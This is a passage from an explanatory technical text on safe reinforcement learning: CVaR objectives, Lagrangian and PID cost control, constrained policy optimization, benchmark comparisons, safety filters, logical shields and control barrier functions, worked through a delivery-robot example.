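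Subtracting v in step 4 is essential. Ordinary policy gradients also subtract a constant from the return, but only to reduce noise, and any constant will do. Here the worst 5% must always contain 5% of the probability. If a change in the policy makes a fall less likely, runs with returns near v move into the worst 5% to fill the gap, and subtracting v accounts for them. Cutting the short route's fall rate from 2% to 1.9% replaces 0.1% of runs at −100 with runs at 10, which raises the CVaR by 0.001 × 110 / 0.05 = 2.2. Without the subtraction, the estimate would be 2.0. If even the worst returns are positive, an update without the subtraction makes the actions in the worst episodes *more* likely. Tamar and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large.

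The method was tested on the game Tetris, with 1, 4, 8 and 16 points for clearing one, two, three and four lines at once. A player can therefore take many small scores or build up the board and wait for a big one. The CVaR policy, trained at the 5% level, had a lower average score than a policy trained with an ordinary policy gradient, but a higher average over its worst 5% of games. The largest difference between the two policies was that the CVaR policy more often avoided deep, narrow gaps, which bring high scores when filled but raise the stack in the meantime.

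The method can also stall. Suppose an untrained robot falls in 10% of its runs. The 5% quantile and every return in the worst 5% of episodes are then −100, so all the weights are zero. Reducing the fall rate to 9% would not change the CVaR either, so the gradient gives no direction for improvement. Greenberg and colleagues connect this to "blindness to success", in which CVaR training tends to miss good strategies because it discards the episodes that contain them.

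### Putting the discarded episodes to use

Several recent methods try to learn from all the episodes. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode but cuts high returns down to a cap. The ideal cap is the α-quantile under the best CVaR policy, which for the robot is 6. With returns capped at 6, the short route averages 3.9 and the long one still averages 5.9, so an ordinary algorithm that maximises the average now chooses the long route. But the designer doesn't know the ideal cap before training, and the paper reports that some environments are sensitive to the minimum cap value.

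Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, instead add a second term, based on quantiles, to the objective. CVaR at 5% is the average of all the quantiles from 0% to 5%, and quantiles, unlike CVaR, allow step-by-step updates that use every episode. They compared this method with earlier ones on three tasks. In the maze task, the shortest path crosses a square whose reward averages −1, like any other step, but has a standard deviation of 30. The plain CVaR gradient never learned a reasonable policy. Return capping earned high returns but did not settle on the safe path in all ten training runs, even with the ideal cap. Their method found the safe path and stayed on it. In a lunar landing task, only their method almost always landed the craft on the side with predictable rewards.

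These results are encouraging but narrow. Each update used a batch of 20 episodes, so at the maze's 10% level the plain method learned from only two episodes per update, which is close to the least favourable setting possible for it. Luo and Delage also altered the tasks to make the risk-averse policy easy to identify. They left out two standard locomotion tasks because agents could earn high returns there while wandering near the start, which made it unclear what risk-averse behaviour would look like. They have no proof that their quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point.

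### Learning the whole distribution of returns

An ordinary value-based agent learns the expected return for each state and action. *Distributional* reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns, from which the agent can compute an average, a variance or a CVaR. Moghimi and Ávila Pires list three ways to represent the distribution: probabilities for a set of categories, a set of quantiles, and a set of sample points called particles.

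In the quantile version, a neural network outputs, say, 20 numbers for each state, which estimate the 2.5%, 7.5%, …, 97.5% quantiles of the return. Training compares each number with targets, each of which is the reward just received plus a discounted quantile of the next state's return. For the 2.5% quantile, the penalty is 0.975 per unit when the estimate is too high and 0.025 per unit when it is too low. The total penalty is lowest when 2.5% of the targets fall below the estimate, which is the definition of that quantile. The average of the lowest few numbers approximates the CVaR.

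A network with too few quantiles can miss rare harm. With 20 evenly spaced levels, the lowest is the 2.5% quantile, where the short route's return is 10. A perfectly trained network would therefore predict 10 at every level and miss the falls. To represent them, it would need more than 25 levels for the short route and more than 500 for the long one.

*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies such a method to spacecraft that inspect a series of objects in orbit. At each decision, the agent penalizes each action by λ times the predicted variance of its return. Raising λ from 0 to 0.3 cuts the variance of the return by about half, from 42.3 to 20.2, and the mean by about a quarter, from 8.96 to 6.66. The learned policies reach 94% to 96% of the highest mean available at their level of variance, so nearly all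 of the drop in the mean comes from the objective rather than from poor training.

### CVaR as protection against wrong probabilities

Chow and colleagues prove that maximising CVaR is the same as maximising the average return when an adversary may alter the probabilities within a limit. At level α, the adversary may multiply the probability of any sequence of events by at most 1/α, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. Chow and colleagues write the result for costs, where the signs are reversed.

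At the 5% level, the adversary can make an outcome at most 20 times as likely. On the short route, it raises the chance of a fall from 2% to 40%, and the average return becomes 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 10 = −34. On the long route, it raises the chance from 0.1% to 2%, and the average becomes 3.88. These averages are the two CVaR values from before. Choosing the long route for its CVaR therefore also guarantees an average return of at least 3.88 if falls are up to 20 times as common as expected.

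This protection doesn't cover events that the designer's model gives zero probability, because the adversary can only multiply the probabilities the model assigns. If the model contains no staircase, a high CVaR is no evidence that the robot will be safe near one.

The factor of 20 applies to the whole episode. An adversary who uses all of it on one step cannot make bad outcomes more likely at any other step, and one who divides it equally between two steps can multiply the probability of a bad outcome at each by about 4.5. CVaR can also be applied afresh at every step. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) calls this a *dynamic* risk measure and calls CVaR of the total a *static* one. With a dynamic measure at the 5% level, the adversary could make two bad steps in a row 400 times as likely. Chow and colleagues consider such measures very conservative.

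Static CVaR has its own drawback, because the best action can depend on what has already happened in the episode. In the formula above, the agent minimises its expected shortfall below a target y. Suppose the target is 6 and the robot has already earned 120 from other deliveries in the same run. A fall with a reward of −100 would leave it with 20, which is still above the target, so avoiding the fall would not improve its score. To act optimally, the agent needs to include its running total in the state. Many practical methods omit this and still work tolerably well, as Tamar and colleagues found in Tetris.

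### Risk measures and constraints

The robot that has already earned 120 points shows a general weakness of including harm in the return, which is that good luck elsewhere can offset the harm. If the harm is an injury to a visitor, no number of deliveries should make up for it, so a separate cost with its own limit is the better choice.

A risk measure also doesn't limit how often the agent fails. Suppose the long route's fall rate were 1%. Its 5% CVaR would be −15.2, still well above −34, so the agent would take it even though that fall rate exceeds the budget of one fall in 200 runs. A risk measure suits problems where gains and losses are in the same units, as in finance, or where the designer distrusts the probabilities and has no particular failure rate in mind. It can also always rank the available policies, whereas a budget may be impossible to meet.

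A designer who wants both a good average and mild worst episodes can maximise a weighted mixture of the average return and the CVaR. The robot switches to the long route once CVaR has about 5% of the weight. The designer can instead constrain the CVaR, so that the agent optimises the average while keeping the average over its worst episodes within a limit. If the robot's 5% CVaR has to be at least 0, the best policy takes the short route in just under 10% of runs. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, derive policy gradient methods for this kind of constrained problem, as does *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014).

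A CVaR limit can also apply to a separate cost, where the worst episodes are those with the highest totals. In the wall-scraping example, the doorway and jamming policies have the same average cost, but a CVaR limit can distinguish between them. At the 5% level, the CVaR of the cost is 1 for the doorway policy and 20 for the jamming policy, because one in five of the jamming policy's worst 5% of runs has 100 scrapes.

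Moghimi and Ávila Pires penalize the excess above a budget, which is closely related to CVaR because the same excess appears in the CVaR formula. If a policy's average excess over a budget of 25 is 0.5, the 5% CVaR of its cost is at most 25 + 0.5 / 0.05 = 35. Their agent tracks the cost so far and takes the budget as an input, so a designer can change the budget after training. They also note that earlier attempts at stricter, risk-sensitive constraints improved results even on benchmarks scored only on average cost. This is some evidence that controlling the worst episodes need not conflict with keeping the average cost within a budget.

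### Overcautious agents

The usual objection to risk aversion is that it makes agents too cautious to be useful. García and Fernández describe a portfolio experiment in which an agent that maximised the Sharpe ratio (the average return divided by its standard deviation) almost never bought the asset that could default. In Greenberg and colleagues' driving benchmark, an agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient stayed too far behind the car in front.

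*Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents that have up to 35 steps to cross a grid with an obstacle and reach a goal. The most risk-averse agents headed straight for the obstacle. Hitting it ended the episode with a certain return of −35, whereas wandering near the edges for 35 steps would usually have given the same return and occasionally a lower one. The paper calls this behaviour reasonable, and it is reasonable under the objective as written. But if the obstacle were a person, the most risk-averse agents would be the most dangerous. Aversion to uncertain returns leads to safe behaviour only if causing harm gives a worse return than every safe alternative.

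Some of the overcaution comes from poor training. In the driving benchmark, Greenberg and colleagues' own algorithm optimised the same CVaR but kept a safe, less extreme distance. Crude rules can also cause it. *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026) compares a risk-averse robot with one that follows a cautious rule based on a single threshold. The rule greatly worsened the average result without making bad outcomes any milder, and in two of three scenarios its bad outcomes were the worst of all the policies tested. The risk-averse robot was cautious only where it mattered. It made a few extra stops at a transmission point to avoid long journeys with a full load, which were heavily penalised.

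Risk aversion also lowers the average return by very different amounts in different problems. In an eight-stage job assignment task, *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) reports that a risk-averse policy lowered the mean from 2.449 to 2.432 (0.7%) and the standard deviation from 0.608 to 0.585 (about 4%). The loss is far smaller than in the spacecraft example, but so is the gain in reliability. A designer can measure this tradeoff for a particular problem by training at several levels of risk aversion and plotting the average return against the average of the worst runs.

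## Training a policy to stay within a cost budget

Some mixture of the delivery robot's two routes meets its budget of one fall in 200 runs, and at some penalty per fall that mixture is among the best policies. The training algorithm has to find both the mixture and the penalty from sampled runs, while the policy that produces those runs keeps changing. One approach adjusts the penalty slightly after every batch of runs. Another calculates at every update how much the policy can change before it goes over budget.

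### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method looks for the policy that maximises, and the price that minimises, the Lagrangian defined earlier from the average return J, the average cost J_c and the budget d:

L(θ, λ) = J(θ) − λ(J_c(θ) − d)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, and λ is the price of one unit of cost. For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant. As Kushwaha and colleagues point out, maximising L is then ordinary reinforcement learning with the penalised reward r − λc, so any standard algorithm can train the policy. The price follows a separate rule:

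λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_c − d))

K is a step size. The penalty weight rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under. It cannot go below zero, because a negative weight would reward harm.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out the training loop:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy, recording rewards and costs separately.
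2. Average the total cost per episode to estimate J_c.
3. Update the price.
4. Update two networks, one that predicts future reward and one that predicts future cost.
5. Move the policy's parameters in the direction (∇J − λ∇J_c) / (1 + λ).
6. Repeat with the new policy.

Dividing by 1 + λ in step 5 stops the updates from growing with λ. Step 4 uses two networks because a single network that predicted r − λc would be out of date whenever λ changed. A common version of the method, PPO-Lagrangian, uses proximal policy optimization (PPO) for step 5. PPO limits how much the policy gains from changing an action's probability in one update.

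### Why the price oscillates

Suppose each batch has 1,000 deliveries, K is 1,000 and the penalty for a fall starts at zero. The robot takes the short route and falls in 2% of deliveries, so the penalty rises by 1,000 × (0.02 − 0.005) = 15 per update. After 15 updates it passes 210.5, and the long route becomes the better choice. The robot then falls in only 0.1% of deliveries, so the penalty decreases by 4 per update until the short route is better again.

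A neural network takes time to change routes. If it needs 10 updates to switch each time the penalty for falling crosses the level where the other route becomes better, the penalty rises to about 360, drops to about 170 and rises again, in cycles of about 60 updates. In each cycle, the robot falls in 2% of runs for 13 updates and in 0.1% for the other 47. The average is about 0.5%, which matches the budget, but about a fifth of the policies along the way fall four times as often as the budget allows.

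Unless the penalty multiplier hits zero, it equals its starting value plus K times the sum of all past excesses over the budget. If the multiplier stays within a fixed range, so does that sum, and the average excess shrinks towards zero as training goes on. This average covers all of training, so the policy in place when training stops may still cross the lobby on every run.

Letting the robot choose at random does not solve the problem. Let p be the probability of the short route. Gradient steps change p at a rate proportional to 4 − 0.019λ, the slope of the penalised return, while the price changes at a rate K(0.019p − 0.004). Setting the first rate's constant to 1 and combining the two gives

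p″ + 0.000361K(p − 0.21) = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with no friction, so the probability swings around 21% and never settles. Stooke and colleagues draw on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which curvature in the objective and the constraint acts as the friction. The robot's return and fall rate are both linear in p, so there is no curvature to damp the swings. Most real problems have some curvature, but Stooke and colleagues still saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in a majority of their test environments.

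A larger K reduces the number of early falls over budget but makes the penalty fluctuate more. The robot has about 210 falls beyond its budget before the penalty first reaches 210.5 when K is 1,000, and about 2,100 when K is 100. Convergence proofs have relied on a penalty that changes more slowly than the policy, so many early policies go over budget.

### Damping with PID control

To a control engineer, the price rule is *integral control*, since it responds to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues add the two other terms of a standard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

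λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

Δ is the current excess, J_c − d. I is the running total of past excesses, which cannot go below zero. D is the rise in cost since the previous batch, or zero if the cost fell.

The proportional term raises the penalty weight as soon as the cost goes over budget and removes the increase once the cost returns to budget. In the robot's spring equation, it adds friction of 0.000361K_P p′, so the swings die out. The derivative term raises the weight when the cost is climbing but still under budget. The integral term is still necessary because, when the fall rate stays at exactly 0.5%, Δ and D are both zero and only the running total can hold the weight at 210.5.

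Stooke and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, including a four-legged one with 12 joints. Raising K_I alone eventually removed the oscillations in cost, but it lowered returns because the penalty weight swung between extremes. With a moderate K_I and a proportional term, the penalty weight stayed fairly steady and returns stayed high. The proportional term reduced the total excess cost over training in all four environments, for every K_I below about 0.1. In another test, adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

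They also made the controller less sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the right weight on the cost penalty also becomes 10 times larger, so the controller needs new settings. Rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient made learning nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

The benefit of PID control elsewhere is less certain. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and an ordinary Lagrangian method on its tasks, even after considerable tuning.

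### Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrangian method corrects a violation after it has happened. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces an algorithm, CPO, meant to keep every policy during training close to the budget. Nobody knows a new policy's cost until it has run, so CPO predicts the cost from the old policy's data.

The prediction uses the *cost advantage* A_c(s, a), which is how much more cost to expect after taking action a in state s than after following the current policy there. The reward advantage A(s, a) is the same quantity for reward. From the current policy πₖ, each update looks for the policy π that will

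maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to J_c(πₖ) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and average KL(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

The states in these averages come from the old policy and the actions from the new one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The policies within δ of the old one form the *trust region*.

The trust region is needed because the predictions become less accurate as the new policy moves away from the current one. If the new policy often enters a corridor that the current one rarely visits, the existing data give too little weight to accidents there. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the predictions as first-order approximations, meaning their value and slope are correct at the current policy but may be wrong further away.

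Suppose the robot currently takes the short route in 15% of runs, which gives a fall rate of 0.385%. CPO can raise that share to at most 21%, and the trust region may allow less. CPO also calculates a new penalty weight at every update instead of accumulating one across updates.

Even an exact solution can go over budget. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost satisfies

J_c(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

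where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400ε. If ε is only 0.01, the policy could exceed its budget by 14, which is useless for a robot whose cost per run is never more than 1. Reducing the bound by a factor of 10 requires a δ 100 times smaller. The theorem therefore shows that small steps limit the violation, but with ordinary settings the limit may be far too high to be any comfort. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never goes over budget if it starts within it, but they rejected it because its steps would be too small in practice.

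CPO's implementation departs from the theorem. Solving the problem exactly would take too much computation for a neural network, so CPO uses linear approximations of the objective and the cost constraint and a quadratic approximation of the trust region, all estimated from samples. It then shortens the step until the estimated constraints hold, but it checks them on the same samples it used to compute the step. If no step in the trust region can bring the cost within budget, CPO ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost.

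Sampling error alone can cause a large violation. Suppose the robot is exactly on budget and the batch contains 1,000 deliveries. The expected number of falls is five, but two would not be unusual. With two falls, the algorithm would measure a rate of 0.2% and calculate that it could raise the share of short routes from 21% to 37%, if the trust region allowed a change that large. The true fall rate would then be 0.8%.

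In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, a 2025 doctoral thesis at MIT, Feng argues that methods based on constrained Markov decision processes still violate their constraints mainly because each update pursues the highest performance the constraint seems to allow. This pushes the policy to the edge of the budget, where limited data and approximation errors are enough to carry it over. Feng's algorithm estimates the risk of a violation during each update and gives more weight to the constraint when that risk is high. Feng claims up to 99% fewer violations than leading methods, with comparable task performance, though the typical reduction may be much smaller.

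A simpler remedy is to train with a stricter budget than the real one. If the robot trains for a fall rate of 0.3%, its best average return drops from 6.84 to 6.42, but it has some room for error. Achiam and colleagues built in this kind of margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. This generally helped agents stay within the real limit.

In one set of CPO experiments, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. In another, they collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout most of training. A Lagrangian method that used the same kind of trust region often corrected too much or too little, although it usually met the limit in the end.

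### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym in 2019 to compare such methods on common tasks. As Stooke and colleagues describe it, a simulated robot moves around an open arena for 1,000 steps, sensing nearby objects through a coarse imitation of lidar. The robots range from a simple point to the four-legged machine from the PID experiments. The robot earns reward for reaching a goal, and a new goal then appears. The simulator scatters hazards at random in each episode, often between the robot and its goal. Touching a hazard incurs a cost but doesn't necessarily slow the robot down, so the quickest way to earn reward is often unsafe.

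In an early comparison on Safety Gym, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better, according to Stooke and colleagues. CPO had looked clearly superior in 2017, but on different tasks, and its theoretical advantage depends on approximations that may work better on some tasks than on others.

Safety-Gymnasium, from 2023, includes navigation tasks of the same type. It also has locomotion tasks, in which robots earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost for moving too fast. Papers that use either benchmark usually report the average return and average cost per episode near the end of training. These averages describe the final policies but omit most of the harm done earlier in training.

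### CSPO, a method from 2026

*CSPO: Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) keeps the Lagrange multiplier but adds a correction for when the policy is over budget. The correction depends on how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters. If g is the excess over the budget and ‖∇g‖ is the slope, the shortest step back to the budget has a length of about g / ‖∇g‖. With an excess of 10, the step is about 5 if the slope is 2 and 0.5 if the slope is 20. A method that ignores the slope can overshoot when it is steep and recover slowly when it is shallow.

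Instead of jumping straight to the boundary, CSPO replaces the price with

λ + α max(0, g) / (‖∇g‖² + a small constant)

The setting α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the correction alone would remove in one full step. With α = 0.3, an excess of 10 would shrink to about 7. With α = 0, the method is PPO-Lagrangian. The correction vanishes once the policy is within budget, so it does not change which solutions satisfy the standard optimality conditions of the original problem.

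Belouadah and colleagues prove that a small enough step reduces the cost when the excess is above a threshold of roughly G_R G_g / α, where G_R and G_g are upper limits on the slopes of reward and cost. In the robot's problem, these limits are 4 and 0.019, so with α = 0.3 the threshold is about 0.25. The robot's excess is never more than 0.015, so the proof would not apply. The method might still work, since the proof assumes the worst case and leaves out the help from the ordinary price.

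They compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, training for 10 million steps with a cost budget of 25. They ran each method five times, changing only the *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator. The table gives average returns on five of the tasks, with average costs in brackets.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPO with PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
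| Ant, speed limit | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,190 (25.3) |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,639 (28.1) | 1,579 (21.4) |
| Point robot, goals | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 22.6 (26.9) | 6.4 (25.1) |
| Point robot, buttons | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 7.0 (25.0) | 1.4 (24.0) |
| Car, buttons | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | 0.85 (33.3) | −1.36 (32.7) |

CSPO met the budget on all nine tasks, and none of these three other methods beat it on these five while staying within budget. But on HalfCheetah, a task with a two-legged robot, CSPO's return was 2,008, compared with 2,798 for the PID method and 2,871 for FOCOPS, another first-order method. Both of those methods also stayed within budget.

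CSPO's clearest improvement is in how quickly it gets back within budget after going over. On the point robot's goal task, this took an average of 3.1 epochs of 20,000 training steps each, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 6.5 for PPO with PID. On Ant, CSPO took 5.2 epochs, PPO-Lagrangian 14.0 and PPO with PID 8.9. However, CSPO did not always have fewer violations. It had 123 on Ant, compared with 122 for PPO-Lagrangian, and 104 on the point robot's button task, compared with PPO-Lagrangian's 83.

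The comparison may also unfairly favor CSPO. Belouadah and colleagues set α to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, but kept the rival methods' settings the same for every task. PID's poor navigation scores are hard to reconcile with its success in 2020, when its designers tuned the controller by hand, used a network with memory and trained for up to 40 million steps. An automatic rule for α controlled costs about as well but did not consistently improve returns. CSPO also needs a good estimate of the cost's slope, which is hard to get when costs are rare.

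### Reading a training run

The most useful plot shows return, cost and the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on cost in the training objective) against training time, with a line at the budget. If the cost and the multiplier oscillate, and the multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost, the multiplier's update rule is causing the oscillation. The multiplier lags because it keeps rising until the cost falls back to the budget. Adding a proportional term to the rule or moderately raising the integral gain K_I is then more likely to help than changing the reward.

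Adding up the cost also helps measure harm during training. Stooke and colleagues sum only the excess over the budget in each batch. For the robot, this gives about 190 excess falls per 60-update cycle, whereas a robot that held the best mixture would have none. The total number of falls is the same for both, since each averages 0.5%. The excess therefore better measures how well the algorithm controls cost, but someone who has to pay for repairs will care about the total.

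Counting the batches that go over budget can mislead. A policy whose expected cost equals the budget will exceed it in about half of all batches by chance. A method that keeps its expected cost well below the budget will exceed it less often, even if it controls the cost no better.

Averages over seeds also hide problems. If two runs end with a cost of 45 and three with a cost of 10, the average is 24, which is within a budget of 25. Averaging the curves can also hide oscillations, because they cancel when they are out of step. Belouadah and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This is sensible for returns, where one lucky run can distort an average, but with five seeds it can discard the most dangerous run. Plotting every seed and reporting the worst is safer.

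The spread across episodes matters as well. *Saute RL* gives these costs for a simulated car that drives to goals, measured during training:

| Method | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Lagrangian with PID | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Saute | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

CPO and the PID method lowered the mean cost, but their 99% quantiles were higher than the unconstrained agent's. The Saute method adds safety information to the state and aims to keep cost within the limit with probability 1, instead of only on average. Its return was 2.81, compared with 2.96 for the unconstrained agent, so the much stricter limit reduced return only slightly on this task. Saute's designers ran the comparison themselves, but the gap in cost is too large for small differences in tuning to explain.

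### Common failures

Some policies meet the budget by doing nothing. Suppose a cautious designer starts the robot's penalty at 10,000 per fall. Even the long route then has a negative score, so the robot stays in its charging dock. With no falls, the penalty drops by only 5 per update, so it takes 800 updates to reach 6,000, where leaving the dock begins to score better than staying. The signs of this problem are a high penalty, a cost far below the budget and a flat return. Achiam and colleagues saw the same problem with fixed penalties. In one task, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost produced policies with enormous costs, and a penalty of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward. Gu, Yang and colleagues warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a budget of zero can have a similar effect.

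Some policies stay within the cost limit for a long time and then breach it. In Achiam and colleagues' circle task, a four-legged robot trained with a Lagrangian method stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose faster than the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the cost penalty, could adjust. A robot too clumsy to reach a hazard has a low cost, so the multiplier drifts towards zero and offers little protection once the robot becomes more capable. A low cost early in training is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a sudden rise in return is a good reason to recheck the cost. The derivative term in PID control can help because it responds to a rising cost before the budget is exceeded.

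The measured cost may also be wrong. If each of the robot's batches has only 20 deliveries, about two thirds of the batches will contain no falls, even on the short route. The penalty for falls drops by 5 after each of those batches and jumps by 45 after a batch with one fall. It still moves in the right direction on average, but most policy updates have no example of a fall to learn from. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) point out in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* that this problem gets worse as training succeeds and violations become rarer. They also note that an average cost does not show whether the current state or action is leading towards a violation.

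The designer can check the measured cost by freezing the final policy and running it on new episodes. For a fall rate near 0.5%, about 5,000 deliveries give a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. If the new estimate is well above the cost in the training log, the policy was probably saved after a batch that had few falls by chance, or the weight on the cost penalty was still oscillating when training stopped.

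## Blocking unsafe actions during learning and after deployment

A limit on how often the final policy falls doesn't prevent the delivery robot from falling while it learns. A Lagrangian method even requires falls during training, because only they raise the penalty that eventually keeps the robot out of the lobby.

Learning by falling may be tolerable if a fall only dents the robot, but not if the robot can land on a visitor. To prevent the first fall, the designer has to supply the information that the robot would otherwise get by falling. This could be a rule, a model of how the robot moves, a controller that already works, or a record of safe runs. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider safe exploration ill-posed without any such knowledge, because nobody could certify even one policy as safe.

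### How a safety filter works

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. At each time step:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter uses a model to predict the state that would follow.
3. It checks whether the robot could still avoid harm from that state.
4. If so, the action goes through unchanged. If not, the filter substitutes a permitted action, often the one nearest to the proposal.
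5. The robot carries out the action, and during training the algorithm records the result.

Step 3 has to look further ahead than the next state. Suppose the robot is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 m

If the filter starts braking only when the robot is 1 m from the wall, the robot will hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s even with full braking. The filter therefore has to keep the robot's distance x from the wall at or above v²/2a, where v is its speed toward the wall and a is its maximum braking deceleration. Control engineers call the set of states that meet this condition a *controlled invariant set* because from every state in the set, some available action keeps the robot in it.

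Suppose the filter runs every 0.1 seconds. The robot is 2.1 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and the policy proposes to hold that speed. In 0.1 seconds the robot would be 1.9 m away and still need 2 m to stop, so the filter rejects the proposal. The nearest permitted action is to brake at about 0.49 m/s², the gentlest braking that leaves enough room to stop. This puts the robot on the edge of the safe set, and from then on it has to brake at full strength.

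A blunter design, the *simplex* filter, hands control to a backup controller whenever the proposed action fails the check. Here the backup would immediately brake at 1 m/s². *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) compares both designs under the name *run time assurance*.

### Shields built from logical rules

A filter can also enforce rules about sequences of events. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write the rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. One of their example rules is that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. The rules must be *safety* rules, meaning that every violation shows up after finitely many steps. "Never enter a wet lobby" is a safety rule, but "deliver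 every parcel eventually" is not, because a parcel could still arrive however late it is.

To build the shield, the designer combines the rule with a simplified model of the environment and solves a game. In each round, the environment chooses an event, and then the robot chooses an action. The robot wins if it never breaks the rule, whatever the environment does. An algorithm can find the states from which the robot can win by starting with all states that obey the rule and repeatedly removing any state where some event would leave the robot with no action that keeps it within the remaining set.

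Suppose the model divides a corridor into squares, and a robot's speed is the number of squares it moves per step. Before each move, the robot can change its speed by at most 1. If it has a speed of 2 and no free squares ahead, it can only slow to 1 and will hit the wall, so the algorithm removes that state. If it has a speed of 3 and two free squares ahead, it can slow to 2, but it will then use up both squares and end in the state just removed. The algorithm therefore removes the earlier state too, although the crash is still two steps away. When there are no more states to remove, the shield permits only actions that lead to the remaining states.

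Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the agent's choice, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions, or after it, where it checks the chosen action and corrects it if necessary. Either way, the shield restricts the agent only where an action could be unsafe. It works with many learning algorithms because it does not depend on how they choose actions. The model can leave out anything that does not affect the rule, such as which parcel the robot is carrying.

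Suppose the delivery robot now has a sensor that detects water before the robot chooses a route, and a shield enforces "never enter the lobby while its floor is wet". The robot can take the short route in the 96% of runs with a dry floor and the long route in the other 4%. Its average return is 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × 6 = 9.84, with a fall rate of 0.1%. Without the sensor, the best return within the 0.5% budget was 6.84. This gain comes from the sensor, and an agent without a shield could also learn to use it, but only by falling in the wet lobby several times.

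A shield of this kind does not account for probabilities. Given the rule "never fall", it would also block the long route on wet days, because a fall there is possible, though unlikely. Without the sensor, it would block both routes every day and leave the robot in its dock. Logical shields are therefore best suited to hazards the robot can rule out completely, while a budget is better for the remaining risk.

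### Control barrier functions

For machines that move continuously, the designer can describe the safe set with a function h of the state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the robot with a braking limit of 1 m/s², h = x − v²/2, where x is the distance to the wall and v²/2 is the stopping distance at speed v.

In the 1940s, Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set if and only if h is not decreasing whenever the system is on the boundary, where h = 0. This condition doesn't specify what a controller should do before the system reaches the boundary. Some later methods required that h never decrease anywhere in the set, which is stricter than necessary. The robot would have to brake fully whenever it moved towards a wall, even one 100 m away.

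*Control barrier functions* relax this requirement. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition as

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. The closer the system gets, the more slowly h may fall, and on the boundary it may not fall at all.

Take α(h) = kh for some constant k. The robot's distance from the wall shrinks at a rate of v, so if u is its acceleration, dh/dt = −v − vu, and the condition becomes

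u ≤ kh/v − 1

With k = 1 and a speed of 2 m/s, the robot may hold its speed but not accelerate when it is 4 m from the wall. At 3 m it must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, and at 2 m it must brake at the full 1 m/s². With k = 5, it may hold its speed until it is 2.4 m away. A larger k therefore lets the robot brake later but leaves less room for errors in the model.

The filter then chooses the action closest to the policy's proposal:

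minimise ½‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

For the large class of machines that Ames and colleagues consider, the condition is linear in u, so the problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. With a single condition and no limit on the inputs, an explicit formula gives the answer. Engineers have used these functions in cars, quadrotors and walking robots.

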